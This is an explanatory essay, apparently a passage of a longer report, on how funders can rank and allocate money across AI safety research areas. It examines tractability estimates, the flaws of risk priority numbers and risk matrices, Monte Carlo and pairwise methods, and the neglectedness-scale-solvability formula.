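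The cost-effectiveness ranking includes importance and neglectedness and has no fixed budget, so it is not a ranking by tractability. Its "cost" covers organisational complexity and the need for coordination as well as money, so a funder can't read the scores as risk reduction per dollar.

A small project can rank ahead of a large one because it costs less. Suppose a resource hub costs $1 million and removes 1% of a risk, while a deterrence strategy costs $100 million and removes 20% of it. The hub removes five times as much risk per dollar, but a funder can't buy a hundred hubs. The funder should pay for the hub first and could still spend most of the money on deterrence.

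The agenda and the survey agree on some of the hard cases. Confidential computing ranks fourth for importance in the agenda but is not among the ten most cost-effective areas, and O'Brien's respondents also rated it as important but comparatively hard. Tamper-proof hardware for model weights shows a similar pattern. The two groups of experts were small and may have shared assumptions, but they answered different questions a year or more apart, so their agreement is better evidence than the precise order in either list.

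Gekker and colleagues disclose that two companies linked to the agenda could benefit if others adopt its recommendations. One is Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluation and auditing, and whose staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The other makes tools for monitoring agents and was co-founded by another author. Gekker and colleagues also report that RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method could favour the companies. Outside experts supplied the scores, which limits the companies' influence over the ranking. I would still want a group with nothing to sell to confirm the second-place ranking of red-teaming specifications before relying on it.

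### Using the Delphi study's mitigation scenario

The Delphi study bears on tractability indirectly. Saeri and colleagues collected ratings of the risks with and without pragmatic efforts to reduce them, and the gap between the two sets might indicate how much of each risk such efforts could remove. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's rounded figures.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new efforts | With pragmatic efforts | Absolute fall | Proportional fall |
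|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% | 8 points | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% |

Dangerous capabilities and competition are practically tied in absolute terms, but competition is well ahead in proportional terms. Weapons and cyberattacks fall by more points than AI systems with conflicting goals but by a slightly smaller proportion, so those two swap ranks.

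Which column to use depends on what the funder wants to know. In the earlier formula, r is the share of a harm that a project removes and h is the expected harm, so the proportional fall corresponds to r and the absolute fall to r × h. The proportional fall is therefore closer to tractability. The absolute fall already includes the size of the risk, so multiplying it by importance would count that size twice.

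Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why the largest risks fell by the most points. Experts may believe these risks are more tractable. Mitigations for them may already be under way. Or the falls may partly reflect higher starting points, because a risk that starts at 20% can fall further than one that starts at 8%. The study's design can't separate these explanations.

If these risks are more tractable, a funder's extra money would achieve more there. If the work is already under way, other people may soon achieve the reduction without the funder's help. Risks that start higher also have more room to fall, so their absolute falls would be larger even if the same efforts cut every risk by half. The unequal proportional falls suggest that something besides this headroom is involved, but each average is uncertain by several percentage points, so the differences could also be noise.

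The experts gave more specific reasons in their comments. One expected concentration of power to persist because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Another thought dangerous capabilities were hard to control because they emerge as AI systems get larger. Neither the comments nor the scenario specified a sum of money. The instructions also included the assumption that the efforts would be cost-effective, which is part of what a funder needs to find out.

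MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a web page based on the same data, orders risks by how much the mitigations reduce mean severity. This order is not a reliable ranking by tractability, because the reductions range only from 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, and small changes in the answers could rearrange much of the list. Saeri and colleagues write that their study leaves tractability "untouched", and they propose a separate Delphi study on how well particular mitigations would work.

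They also warn against ignoring a catastrophic risk because nobody knows how to mitigate it. Such a risk might call for restrictions on deployment, a pause in developing the most capable systems, or preparation for its effects. A low score for research on one remedy shouldn't rule out the others.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Experts can estimate what a bigger test suite would cost, but nobody knows whether developing a reliable way to detect deception in any future AI system would cost $10 million or $10 billion. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt suggests how to estimate the value of extra work when even the order of magnitude of the cost is unclear.

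He assumes that a problem has a difficulty D, which the funder doesn't know. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. By "unknown difficulty" he means roughly that no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, has more than a 30% probability of containing D.

With so little information, he argues, the probability should be spread fairly evenly over orders of magnitude. As an approximation, let it be exactly even between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The probability of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

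P = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is $1 million and y is $10 billion, the range covers four factors of ten, and each has a 25% probability of containing D. Doubling total spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $2 million to $4 million or from $2 billion to $4 billion.

If a field has already spent z without success, the lower part of the range drops out. The chance of success from each further unit of money becomes

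1 / (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose a field has spent $100 million without solving the problem. Each extra $1 million has about a 0.2% chance of solving it, so another $10 million has about a 2% chance. If the field had spent only $10 million, another $10 million would double the total and have a 10% chance. Raising the upper limit y from $10 billion to $1 trillion only halves the 2%.

Using the model also avoids relying on a single best guess. A funder who thinks the problem will take exactly $105 million would conclude that a $10 million grant is certain to solve it, while one who thinks it will take $200 million would conclude that the grant is useless. If neither knows the difficulty to within a factor of ten, a 2% chance of success is a more reasonable estimate than 100% or zero.

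Cotton-Barratt gives several cases where the model fails. A project may include a large, predictable cost, such as building a laboratory, so it can't succeed with only the first few million dollars. A slow but certain method may limit how difficult the problem can be. The problem may also be impossible to solve with any sum. And researchers often know more than the model assumes. For example, nobody thinks an extra $100 could finish a fusion reactor today, although the formula gives it a small chance.

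The all-or-nothing assumption doesn't suit much of AI safety research either. A monitoring tool that catches 60% of an agent's errors is still useful. For such work, it makes more sense to estimate the share of harm removed. The assumption fits better where partial success could give false confidence, as with a deception detector that the most capable systems can fool.

The value of a grant depends not only on its probability of success but also on when someone else would have solved the problem. If another team would have solved it three years later, the grant makes the solution available three years earlier. That could be worth a lot if the danger arrives within those three years, but little if it arrives in twenty years.

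### Do problems differ by more than a hundredfold?

The EA Forum's *Tractability* entry cites Thomas Kwa (2022), who claims that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability under certain assumptions. The main assumption, which follows from the model above, is that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of the problem.

If doubling the resources spent on a baseline problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the existing resources, to get equally far. A thousandfold increase would probably solve more than 10% of most problems that can be solved at all. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved by one doubling. Important problems that easy are rare, presumably because someone has usually solved them already. For most problems, one doubling would then solve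 between 1% and 100% of the problem.

This is a useful check on extreme scores. A funder who rates one research area as a thousand times more tractable than another should be able to explain what is unusual about them. But there are several reasons why the true range could be wider:

- A doubling can be worth almost nothing at one stage and a great deal at another. If a prototype of secure hardware costs $50 million, going from $1 million to $2 million achieves little, while going from $40 million to $80 million could finish it.
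- Some problems may have no solution, or no known way to start. A proof that a general-purpose AI system will never cause harm might be one of these, and its tractability could be far below 1% per doubling.
- Research can increase a risk. If work on forecasting new abilities mainly helps developers build them faster, its tractability is negative, and no hundredfold range of positive numbers includes it.

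The claim also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. A grant that halves accidental deletions by AI agents might solve only 0.5% of "making AI agents safe". The broad definition makes the work look a hundred times less tractable, though the grant prevents the same deletions. If the funder also estimates importance for the broad problem, that estimate rises and the two changes cancel out. They don't cancel if one expert rates the importance of the broad problem and another rates the tractability of the narrow one.

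Kwa's range applies to doublings, so it doesn't limit differences per dollar. Doubling a $1 million field costs a thousandth as much as doubling a $1 billion field. If each doubling solves 10% of its field's problem, each dollar added to the smaller field solves a thousand times as large a share. O'Brien's respondents considered a fixed $10 million, so their answers could reasonably differ by much more than a hundredfold if the scale allowed it.

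Even a hundredfold range is large compared with some other differences between AI risks. For the five Delphi risks in the table above, the probability of catastrophe without new efforts ranges from 16.6% to 21.5%, a factor of about 1.3. The catastrophes may differ much more in size, but if two of these risks had similar consequences, a tenfold difference in tractability would outweigh the difference in probability.

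## Combining the scores into one ranking

To weigh tractability against probability, a funder has to combine them in one calculation. Engineers have two established ways to combine severity and likelihood. They multiply the scores to get a *risk priority number*, or they look up the pair of scores in a *risk matrix*. Both methods are quick and work without data on failure rates, but both can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

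### Multiplying three scores

An engineer rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. A 10 stands for the worst harm, a failure that is very likely, or one that is impossible to detect. The risk priority number (RPN) is the product:

RPN = S × O × D

Suppose a team scores two ways an AI agent can fail. Deleting a live database gets 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection. The detection score is low because tests on a copy of the data usually reveal the fault. Writing insecure code gets 5, 6 and 8. Multiplying the three scores gives 54 for deleting the database and 240 for writing insecure code, so the team works on the insecure code first.

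Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, asks whether being able to detect a hazard makes it less severe. It doesn't, but detection can reduce the expected harm. If tests catch 99 faults in 100 and engineers repair them, only one in 100 reaches a customer. Expected harm is then severity × frequency × the share of faults that escape, which has the same form as the RPN. The RPN goes wrong because it multiplies ranks rather than quantities, as *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* points out. A detection score of 2 might mean that 1% of faults escape or that 20% do.

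The multiplication also produces gaps and odd ties. Only 120 values between 1 and 1,000 are possible, according to Quality Digest, and the two highest below 1,000 are 900 and 810. A failure rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection has an RPN of 120, and so does one rated 2, 6 and 10. The first could kill someone, though tests would probably catch it, while the second is a nuisance that no test would find. An engineer who ranks failures by RPN has no reason to work on the first one sooner.

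### Looking up a pair of scores

A risk matrix has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a petroleum magazine's summary of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes how oil companies use one:

1. They choose the number of rows, columns and colours. Five by five is the most common size.
2. They list the events that could go wrong and the possible outcomes of each.
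3. They estimate the loss from each outcome and its probability.
4. They place each outcome in a cell.
5. They rank the outcomes by the scores of their cells. Red usually means that the company must act, yellow that it should monitor the risk and reduce it if possible, and green that the risk is acceptable.

Risk matrices most often score each cell by multiplying likelihood by consequence, according to Wall's *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (2011). One US Army matrix in the paper gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and consequence a weight of 0.6. Wall describes its scores as products too, but they are actually weighted sums. An almost certain event (5) with serious consequences (3) gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8, and a highly likely catastrophe (4 and 4) gets 4.0. In a product, the weights couldn't affect the ranking, because they would multiply every score by the same 0.24.

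### When adding works better than multiplying

Let severity level s stand for 10ˢ deaths, and let likelihood levels 1 to 5 stand for 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. The table compares three failures.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Product | Sum | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Occasional accident | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Occasional disaster | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

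Multiplying the scores puts the accident above the catastrophe, although the catastrophe has ten times as many expected deaths. Adding them gives the right order. The levels on both scales are logarithms, since each step stands for a tenfold increase, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If l is the likelihood level, the probability is 10 to the power l − 5, so

expected deaths = 10ˢ × 10^(l − 5) = 10^(s + l − 5)

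If two failures have the same sum of severity and likelihood scores, they have the same expected deaths, and each extra point in the sum means ten times as many. The product of the scores doesn't track expected deaths in this way. For a given sum, it is largest when the two scores are equal, so multiplying favours middling risks over rare catastrophes. A disaster that scores 3 on both scales gets 9, while a catastrophe that scores 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood gets 5, although their expected deaths are equal. This bias is serious in a ranking of AI risks, because funders often most want to compare the rare catastrophes with everything else.

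Products also depend on how the analyst numbers the levels. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel surveyed 30 papers that recommended and demonstrated risk matrices. In 25 of them a higher score meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower score did. If an analyst reverses both scales in the example, so that 1 is the worst level, the catastrophe becomes (1, 5) and the accident (4, 3). Their products are 5 and 12, and since lower is now worse, the catastrophe moves ahead of the accident even though no estimate has changed. The sums become 6 and 7, which leaves the catastrophe first, as before. Starting the scales at 0 also changes the products. Krisper warns that a single zero makes the whole product zero, as it would for the catastrophe (4 × 0 = 0).

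Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the boundaries between categories and found that a small change could rearrange the ranking considerably. JPT reports that ascending consequence scores, the more common kind, are an exception, so this instability may affect fewer matrices than the numbering problem does.

Adding the scores is right only if one step up represents the same ratio on both scales. Suppose severity still rises tenfold per level, but the likelihood levels are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. A failure with severity 3 and likelihood 2 has 100 expected deaths, and one with severity 2 and likelihood 4 has 40, but adding ranks the second higher, with 6 points to 5. To correct the order, the analyst would have to give each likelihood point a weight of about 0.3, the base-10 logarithm of 2.

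Car makers already add scores under the safety standard ISO 26262. According to Krisper, they rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales. A total of 7 puts the hazard in class A, and a total of 10 puts it in class D, which has the strictest requirements. The wording of the levels can be ambiguous. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those an average driver meets once a month or more, so a situation met six times a year could fit either. Moving a borderline hazard from class D to class C can halve the development effort, which gives manufacturers a reason to choose the lower score.

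### Cox's criticisms and their conditions

The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Cox (2008). His results each hold under different conditions, and some are more worrying for a funder than others.

Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A calculation for a three-by-three matrix shows why the share is so low. Assume that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, are independent and are equally likely to take any value. With one red cell, five green and three yellow, the chance that two random hazards are one red and one green is

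2 × 1/9 × 5/9 ≈ 12%

For all other pairs, the colours don't show which hazard is worse. Two red hazards have the same rating, and some yellow hazards are worse than some red ones. The percentage depends on the hazards and the matrix. The colours would work better for a funder whose list contains only trivial errors and likely catastrophes, but that funder would have little need for a matrix.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's proofs, shows that better colouring can't remove the problem. Hazards with the same product of probability and severity lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. A curve through the border between two neighbouring cells therefore leaves some larger risks in the supposedly safer cell. Cox sets three conditions that are weaker than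 a perfect order: every red risk should exceed every green one, small changes shouldn't turn green straight into red, and equal risks should get the same extreme colour as far as possible. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one pattern meets these conditions: green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found inconsistently coloured matrices in most of the papers they examined.

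Very different risks can also get the same rating, which Cox calls *range compression*. This happens whenever a category is broad, and it is worst when the top category has no upper limit. In an example from Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, every loss above $20 million gets the highest score, so a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo oil spill, counts the same as a loss just over $20 million. The catastrophic level in the Delphi study also has no upper limit.

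An open-ended frequency scale can reverse the order of two risks. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the larger spill would get a higher severity rating and therefore a higher priority. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. An AI system's minor error that occurs thousands of times a day could be ranked too low in the same way.

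Cox showed that a risk matrix can order risks worse than chance, but only when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the most severe hazards are the rarest. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) set out his construction in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* Every hazard satisfies frequency = z − severity, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale into low and high. Let z be 0.75 and the dividing line 0.5. A hazard with frequency 0.6 and severity 0.15 has a risk (frequency × severity) of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium because its frequency is high. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 has a higher risk, 0.14, but is rated low. All the medium hazards have risks below 0.125 and all the low ones have risks above it, so the matrix misorders every pair of one medium and one low hazard, while random guessing would get half of them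 right.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether this happens with real hazards, using 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They had Canadian data on how common each infection was and rated severity themselves. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but the matrix didn't put any lower risk above a higher one. A reversal appeared only after they generated four extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. One of these had a risk of 0.5 and landed in the medium category, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was in the low one. Range compression was easy to find, since risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000.

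Severity and likelihood are likely to be negatively correlated in a list of AI failures too, because the list runs from everyday errors to disasters that have never happened. Vatanpour and colleagues add that managers usually work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. But the blood data suggest that even a strong negative correlation needn't reverse the whole ranking, as it does in Cox's example. A funder can check its own ranking by roughly estimating the likelihood and severity of a few failures near the borders between categories.

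Cox also concluded that the categories can't support an efficient allocation of resources. They don't show what it would cost to reduce a risk, or how much a given amount of spending would reduce it. They also can't be added up, because they don't define how many low risks equal a medium one.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that most of them matter only when people use a matrix on its own. He says a matrix gives people in a workshop something to argue about, helps them stay on track and shows decision-makers the main risks at a glance. If a risk is in the top ten, he writes, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. He also recommends defining each risk clearly and estimating costs and benefits separately. Talbot helped build software that includes risk matrices, so he isn't a neutral judge.

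Talbot's defence works for sorting a long list into risks to study now and risks to leave for later. It is weaker when funders use the matrix to decide which projects get money, because the project ranked third may then be funded while the one ranked fourth is not. Talbot also writes that adding the scores gives the same priorities in practice as multiplying them, but the example of the rare catastrophe contradicts this. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions and found none.

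There is better evidence on whether a matrix communicates well. For *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. They modelled their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood level is five times as high as the one before. Participants saw one or two hypothetical flood risks, either in a matrix or in a short text, and answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

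In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got 7.60 questions right on average and those with text got 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right did slightly better, averaging 7.75. In the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues changed the labels on the axes. The average was 7.61 when the levels were numbered 1 to 5 and 10.39 when they were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, even though the researchers had told both groups that each level was five times the last. The improvement persisted when they left out questions that people could answer by reading the labels.

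These results support a modest version of Talbot's claim. In the second experiment, participants scored higher with either kind of matrix than with text on a combined measure that included easier questions. But even with the better labels, they got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. The experiments tested the public rather than professional risk managers, and a matrix may help more when there are twenty risks to compare instead of two.

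The new labels can also be multiplied if each level really is five times the last, because they are then proportional to the quantities they represent. Multiplying them gives the same ranking as adding the level numbers. The condition is harder to meet for severity, since the Register's impact scale is only ordinal.

### How car makers replaced the risk priority number

The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US trade body, suggested in its manual that engineers should not use the RPN as their main way of assessing risk (AIAG, 2008). AIAG and VDA, the German car industry's association, later replaced the RPN with *action priority* tables in a joint handbook (AIAG, 2019). SAE International, an engineering standards body, introduced action priority in its own standard, *J1739* (2021).

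Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the ratings. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection, and assigns a high, medium or low priority. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, a high priority means the team must find a way to prevent the failure, detect it better or make it less likely, and a medium priority means it should. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) adds that teams document the actions they have taken and confirm that these worked.

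A table avoids doing arithmetic on ordinal scores because its authors can decide the priority of each combination directly. A potentially fatal fault no longer has to tie with an undetectable nuisance. The table still depends on their judgement, and sorting up to 1,000 combinations into three groups leaves many ties. Three groups are enough for an engineer who has to deal with every high-priority fault before the car goes on sale, but a funder with 40 high-priority projects and money for ten would need another way to choose.

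### Carrying the uncertainty through

Krisper recommends replacing scores with ranges of actual quantities. For each failure, the analyst gives ranges for the probability and the loss. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the two and repeats this thousands of times, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*. This produces a distribution of expected losses for each failure and a ranking of the failures for every draw.

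Suppose the best guesses for failure A are a 1% probability and a $1 billion loss, and each could be ten times too high or too low. For failure B, they are 10% and $50 million, and each could be wrong by a factor of two. These are 90% ranges, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The best guesses give an expected loss of $10 million for A and $5 million for B, so A ranks first. In the simulation, A ranks first in only about 63% of draws, but its average expected loss is about $70 million, compared with $6 million for B, because a tenfold underestimate adds far more than a tenfold overestimate takes away.

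The funder therefore learns that the order is quite uncertain, even though A's average expected loss is almost 12 times as large. A single score would hide both facts. However, this method requires someone to supply believable ranges and say which errors are likely to occur together. If A is an AI catastrophe without precedent, the width of its range is itself a guess, and most of the $70 million comes from that guess about how wrong the best estimates could be.

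A distribution also lets funders apply their own attitude to losses, which Wall thinks matrices handle badly. In his example, an official is deciding whether to protect buildings against earthquakes. Geologists and engineers supply a model of how often earthquakes occur, how strong they are and how much damage they do, and the simulation produces a distribution of costs over 20 years. The official then decides what level of cost counts as a loss. The risk is significant if that level is 20 units but not if it is above about 27.8, even though the forecast is the same. In a matrix, the person who colours the cells has already made that choice, often without asking the official.

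Weather forecasters have found a compromise between a full distribution and a matrix. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) point out a flaw in matrices with separate severity categories. Suppose a warning requires a probability of at least 10% in some category. One forecast gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% probability each, and another gives moderate rain 11% and the other two zero. Only the second triggers a warning, although the first has a 27% probability of at least moderate rain. Taggart and Wilke therefore ask for the probability of rain at or above each severity level, and use the highest warning that any of these probabilities triggers. They also provide a method for scoring the forecasts afterwards, which rewards forecasters for giving their honest probabilities.

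The Delphi study already collected the data this method needs. In the earlier example, an expert assigned probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the five levels of harm. That means a 50% chance of at least substantial harm, a 20% chance of at least severe harm and a 5% chance of catastrophe. A funder can compare risks on these three figures without deciding how many points a catastrophe is worth.

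### Comparing pairs and keeping criteria apart

In *pairwise comparison*, judges see two failure modes at a time and choose the worse one, or see two projects and choose the one they would fund first. Nobody has to decide whether a harm is a 3 or a 4, so it doesn't matter if one judge scores more harshly than another. Analysts often turn the choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a strength w and

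P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If judges choose an epidemic over a power cut in three of four comparisons, the model gives the epidemic three times the strength, but this doesn't mean it is three times as bad. Almost everyone would say that 200 deaths are worse than 100, so the model would give a huge ratio of strengths for a twofold difference in harm. An analyst who needs quantities has to ask judges how many times worse one item is than another. The analyst can then check the answers against each other. A judge who says that A is ten times as bad as B, and B five times as bad as C, should also say that A is about 50 times as bad as C.

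Pairwise comparison takes many judgements. The 105 research areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues make 5,460 pairs, whereas rating each area on two scales takes 210 ratings. Judges can share the pairs and skip most of them, as long as enough comparisons link every area to the others. But the ranking is only relative, so a funder can't tell from it whether even the top area is worth the money.

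A funder can also publish a separate list for each criterion instead of combining the scores, as Gekker and colleagues did for importance and cost-effectiveness. Unless one option is at least as good as the others on every criterion, the funder then has to decide how much tractability would make up for a loss of importance, and explain why. This takes more work than multiplying the scores, but anyone who wants to challenge the trade-off can see it.

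### What the "promise" score can support

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied mean agreement on importance by mean agreement on tractability, so their "promise" score has the same form as a two-factor RPN. The choice to multiply makes little difference to their top five areas. Adding the means instead leaves these areas in the same order, apart from a tie for second place, and so does numbering the answers from 0 to 4. All ten means lie between 4.2 and 5, and over such a narrow range a product gives almost the same ranking as a sum.

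The ratio between two scores may not match the ratio between the quantities behind them. Forecasting new abilities scores 21.25 and access control 13.06, a ratio of 1.6. If each point of agreement stood for a doubling of the underlying quantity, the ratio would be about 3.4, and if it stood for a tenfold increase, about 56. The respondents never said what a point stood for. Small gaps between scores also mean very little, because a single rater's answer can change the order.

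Comparing the areas on each criterion separately, without multiplying the scores, gives a more cautious result. Among the five areas, forecasting new abilities scores at least as high on both criteria as the tests for deception, the oversight of agents and the tests of hacking ability. The weapons tests score lower than forecasting on importance but higher on tractability. A funder who trusts the mean scores could therefore shortlist forecasting and the weapons tests. To compare these two with access control in terms of harm prevented, the funder would have to ask the experts what share of the expected harm $10 million would remove and how far off that estimate could be.

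## From a ranking to a division of the budget

Even if the experts answered that question and ranked forecasting new abilities above the weapons tests and access control, the funder still wouldn't know how much to give each area. Giving everything to the top-ranked area is usually a mistake, because the first million dollars in an area tends to pay for better projects than the tenth, and other funders may already have paid for the best ones. The estimates behind the ranking are also uncertain, and some grants are worth making mainly for what the funder learns from them.

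### Dividing 100 units among three failure modes

Returns *diminish* when each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In the sandbox example, others spent $20 million a year, the remaining harm was $60 million, and an extra $5 million removed a tenth of it. If every doubling of spending removes the same amount of harm, the first extra dollar averts about $1.34 of harm. The average is $1.20 per extra dollar for the $5 million grant and $0.93 for doubling spending to $40 million. Once total spending passes about $27 million, the next dollar averts less than a dollar of harm.

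These returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that equal percentage increases in spending do equal amounts of good. 80,000 Hours thinks returns within a problem area most likely diminish this way, although they may increase at very small scales. Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty gives roughly the same curve.

For example, a funder might have 100 units of money to divide among three failure modes with weights of 60, 30 and 10. The weight w is proportional to the good that each doubling of spending would do, so it already combines importance with tractability. If total spending on a failure mode is x, the next unit does good in proportion to w/x. The funder gets the most from the budget when this ratio is the same for all three failure modes, because otherwise moving money from one with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio would do more good. If nobody else is spending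 on them, the best division is therefore 60, 30 and 10 units.

If others already spend 80 on the first failure mode, the total available is 180. The best totals are 108, 54 and 18, so the funder should add 28, 54 and 18.

| Failure mode | Weight | Grant if nobody else spends | Grant if others spend 80 on cyberattacks | Grant if others spend 200 on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | 60 | 60 | 28 | 0 |
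| Theft of AI models | 30 | 30 | 54 | 75 |
| Faulty medical advice | 10 | 10 | 18 | 25 |

In the last column, cyberattacks get nothing, although they still have the largest weight.

A small donor may be right to fund only one failure mode. Suppose others spend 60, 20 and 10 on the three failure modes, which makes the ratios 1, 1.5 and 1. A donor with up to 10 units should give them all to preventing model theft. 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes individuals, who can focus on only one or two areas, from large groups, which should probably spread over several.

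Funders who don't coordinate can overreact to the same gap. If two funders with 100 units each see others spending 80 on cyberattacks, each might add 28 to cyberattacks and 54 and 18 to the other two failure modes. The totals would then be 136, 108 and 36, while the best division of the combined 280 is 168, 84 and 28. Cyberattacks would be 32 units short because each funder looked at past spending without knowing the other's plans.

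The logarithmic curve can't hold down to zero spending, because it would make the first dollar infinitely valuable. A funder who took it literally would give a little money to every failure mode on the list, including many where the grant would be smaller than the cost of assessing it.

### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours wants to know the good done per extra dollar, and splits it into three ratios:

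good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three ratios are scale, solvability and neglectedness. The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability, so it cancels when the ratios are multiplied, as does the percentage increase in resources.

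In the sandbox example, solving one percentage point of a $60 million problem is worth $600,000. An extra $5 million is a 25% increase and solves 10% of the problem, or 0.4 points for each 1% increase. A 1% increase costs $200,000. The product is

600,000 × 0.4 × (1 / 200,000) = 1.2

which is the same $1.20 per dollar as before.

The split is most useful when returns are logarithmic. Let I be the importance of the whole problem, R the resources already going to it, and p(r) the share that total resources r would solve. The value of the next dollar is I × p′(R), where p′ is the slope of the curve. This equals

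I × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R)

where the term in square brackets is solvability and 1/R is neglectedness. If p(r) = k × ln(r) + c, then p′(R) = k/R and solvability equals k, however much others have spent. Neglectedness then captures the whole effect of their spending. With any other curve, solvability changes as money comes in, and an old estimate of it goes out of date.

80,000 Hours applies the formula cautiously. Two points on its scale stand for a factor of ten. It treats problems within three points of each other as close, and has reasonable confidence in a difference of four points, a factor of 100. Its scores suggest that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

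### One fact in three scores

Someone who scores the factors by intuition can easily count one fact several times. If nobody is working on a failure mode, a funder might give it two extra points for neglectedness, two for scale because the harm is still there, and two for solvability because the easy projects are still available. Those six points amount to a thousandfold advantage. If the lack of attention justified only a tenfold one, the funder has overrated the problem by a factor of 100. One remedy is to ask how large and how solvable each problem would be if all of them received the same attention. The exact formula also avoids the error if the scorer keeps to the definitions and applies all three to the same problem.

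A narrow enough definition can make almost anything look neglected. A funder could define the problem as "AI agents that delete dentists' records" and find that nobody funds work on it. But sandboxes built for other businesses would also protect dentists, so a project just for dentists might add very little. 80,000 Hours counts only direct spending under neglectedness, but lowers the solvability score when other people's work already helps indirectly. It also assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise, which prevents division by zero.

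A more basic objection is that calculating the three factors separately seems pointless, because their terms cancel and a funder who knows all three already knows the value of an extra dollar. Defenders reply that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. A funder can look up budgets, and a specialist may have a better idea of what doubling a field would achieve than of what another $1,000 would. This is a good practical reason to use the formula, but the result is no more reliable than the estimate of solvability, which 80,000 Hours describes as typically the hardest factor to score.

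### When the crowded area is the better choice

Other people's spending matters mainly as evidence about which projects remain. A contributor to the EA Forum's page *Cause prioritization* therefore calls neglectedness "just a heuristic for tractability" and prefers to assess importance and tractability directly, at current margins. The contributor accepts that neglectedness may help someone scan thousands of possible causes. A funder who has real proposals to read learns much less from the field's total budget.

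Money can also do more good in a less neglected area. Suppose two industries are each building a system for reporting AI incidents. Each system costs $20 million and is useless until complete. Others have spent $18 million on the first and $2 million on the second. Another $2 million would finish the first system but would leave the second unfinished and still useless, although the second is nine times as neglected.

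New areas also have set-up costs. *A cause can be too neglected*, by saulius, gives the examples of baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes, animal welfare problems whose neglect at first looked like an advantage. Because almost nobody works on them, anyone who starts has to acquire the basic knowledge without earlier work to build on. The same would probably be true of a failure mode that no AI researcher has studied, so the first grant might pay for definitions and data before it reduced any harm.

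Good projects also run out sooner when the problem is smaller. If a problem offers $10 billion of worthwhile projects, plenty may remain after $100 million of spending. A problem with $2 million of worthwhile projects could be nearly exhausted after $1 million.

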